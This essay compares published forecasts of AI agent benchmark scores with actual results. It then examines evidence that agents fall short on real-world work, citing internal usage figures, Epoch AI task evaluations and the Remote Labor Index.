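*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that the best OSWorld score would be 65% in August 2025. It also predicted that a leading company would reach 80% privately in December and release a model that good in April 2026. Epoch AI expected a score above 85% by the end of 2025.

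The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by August 2025. That month, Aaron Staley pointed out in a comment under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the best score was about 75%.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: OSWorld at 65% in August 2025 | 60.8% in August, 69.9% in early October |
| *AI 2027*: OSWorld at 80% in public by April 2026 | 80.4% in April |
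| Epoch AI: OSWorld above 85% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% in December with ten attempts per task, 90.2% in July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified at 85% in August 2025 | About 75% |
| Cotra: software horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week in November |

The OSWorld predictions in *AI 2027* were very good, about two months early for 65% and right for 80%. Some of this was luck, because XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark after the scenario came out, and nobody knows what the 2026 agents would have scored on the old version. The private prediction for December is hard to check. Epoch AI was too optimistic by at most seven months.

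In January 2026, Cotra forecast only a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. The horizon seems to have reached about 40 hours before the end of the year, although METR had changed its tasks since January.

Forecasters who extended the trends predicted when agents would reach particular benchmark scores to within several months, with some forecasts too early and others too late. That accuracy is little evidence that the scores mean what people take them to mean. An agent reached 80% on OSWorld when forecasters expected, but benchmark forecasts can't establish whether it could do 80% of anyone's computer work.

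### What happens on real work?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the internal horizons work out to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

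A ratio of 33 to 41 is about five doublings, close to the size of the computer-use gap. Interfaces seem unlikely to explain most of this ratio, because OpenAI and Google build their own harnesses and decide what their own agents may do, so few employers are better able to remove friction. More likely causes are missing context and work that's harder to specify and grade than a benchmark task. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks were impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

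The benchmark-based figures are also estimates. Naam derived them from a general index of AI capability, so part of the ratio may come from that conversion.

Models did poorly on two of METR's newest tasks, in which the interface hardly matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reading and grading an argument requires no menus, clicking or login, so these are almost entirely failures of judgement.

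Epoch AI tested six recent models on a broader set of tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It graded them by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

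In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These failures look like poor judgement rather than interface problems such as a missing command or a blocked website. A model that can't tell that someone else's draft is better won't improve its own by checking it again. Some of the shortfall may still come from a lack of context, since an Epoch AI employee has read years of the group's earlier work and knows what its readers care about. Epoch AI could test this by giving the same tasks to skilled outside researchers.

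The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of jobs. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as product animations and architectural drawings, which took professionals a median of about 11 hours. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on six projects (2.5%). Agents have improved so much since then that this score is a poor guide to their current abilities, but the reasons for failure are still informative.

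Lack of access caused few of the failures, because the agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Nearly half of the rejected work was of poor quality (childish drawings, for example), and more than a third was incomplete, such as a video that was much too short. These are mostly failures of skill, though an agent whose interface doesn't let it watch its own video will have trouble noticing that the video ends early.

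About one in six had files that were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format, and these failures are the hardest to classify. An agent without the right 3D program may have no way to produce a proper file, which is friction. If it has the program but delivers the file without opening it, it has failed to check its work. Rerunning the project with the client's own software available to the agent would show which it was.
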